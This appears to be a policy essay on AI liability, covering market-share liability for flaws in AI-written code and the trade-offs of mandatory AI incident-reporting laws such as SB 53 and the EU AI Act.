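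One argument for using this remedy with AI is that a hospital whose data leaked through a flaw in AI-written code may be unable to learn which model wrote the line, and it seems unfair for the developers to benefit from the missing record. The exception for companies that prove their innocence would also give developers a reason to keep good records. A developer that reliably labelled the code its models wrote could show that the faulty line wasn't its own, whereas labelling now mostly attracts blame.

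But companies made DES to one formula, so each company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. AI models differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the first developer's model causes 90 of 100 harms. At $10,000 a harm, the total is $1 million and each developer pays $500,000. If the first developer eliminates all 90 of its harms, the total falls to $100,000 and each pays $50,000. The first developer has prevented $900,000 of harm but saved only $450,000, and its competitor has saved the same amount without doing anything. In general, a developer with a market share of *s* saves only *s* times the value of the harm it prevents.

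A court could reduce this problem by having the models tested. If developer A has 60% of the market and its model writes a certain flaw in 10% of tests, while B has 40% and a rate of 30%, their weights are 6 and 12 (0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 30), so A should pay one third and B two thirds. This goes beyond what *Sindell* decided, and it works only if the developers kept the old snapshots.

It would also be hard to agree on how to define the market. Sales figures leave out models that people download for free, and neither downloads nor tokens measure how often a model did the kind of work that went wrong. The person responsible for a modified model may be anonymous or have no money, so a court that wanted somebody to pay might make the base model's developer pay for a change someone else made.

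Another limit is that the remedy solves only the problem of identifying the maker. Sindell's lawyers could point to a rare cancer associated with DES, but suicide and rejection by employers are common without AI, and market shares can't show whether a model contributed to either. The remedy is probably best suited to faults that most models share and that leave a recognisable trace, such as the log injection flaws in Veracode's tests. It fits deepfakes badly, because the base models differ and the main wrongdoer is the person who made the picture.

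### Arguments against broader reporting duties

A broad reporting duty could produce far more reports than anyone could read. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, its own estimate of 1.2 million a week would mean over 60 million reports a year, about 500 times as many as NASA gets from aviation. Reading them at five minutes each would take 2,500 people working full time. A sensible law would require a full report for a suspected death and, for common events, regular totals with the counting method and model versions. Totals would also reveal diffuse harms that can't be seen in any single report.

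Cost is a more complicated objection. OpenAI said that stronger security for testing and training its models had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the company's proposals could also protect its lead, since smaller competitors would find such costs harder to bear. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a large company asks for regulation. But most of the expense described in the article comes from monitoring and securing models, and reporting a harm the company already knows about costs comparatively little. SB 53 already exempts developers with smaller models, and only those with revenue above $500 million can be fined.

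Privacy is harder to protect. The most informative report on a suicide would include the conversation, which may contain the worst moments of someone's life and the names of other people. Removing the names may not be enough, because the story can still identify a family. A developer can usually leave the transcript out of the first report and give the model version, the dates, the type of failure and the result of rerunning the exchange on a newer model. An investigator could ask for the transcript later, with the family's consent or a court order. Some people object to the developer searching their conversations at all, and these measures don't address that objection.

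The strongest argument against these laws is that legal exposure discourages honesty. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack even though SB 53 didn't require it to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed the company and then sued it in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Even if the suit is justified, another company's lawyers could conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying less.

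Compulsory reporting removes some of that choice, but the penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. A developer facing a much larger lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine, or file a report too vague to help anyone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from using the reported facts.

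Full immunity would go too far, because it would take compensation away from victims in exchange for information that might not help them. A law could instead bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but let them demand the logs and test results behind it. Developers would then risk little by writing frank reports, and victims could still sue. A promise like the FAA's to pilots could also protect developers that report a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's definition of a serious incident clearly requires such reports.
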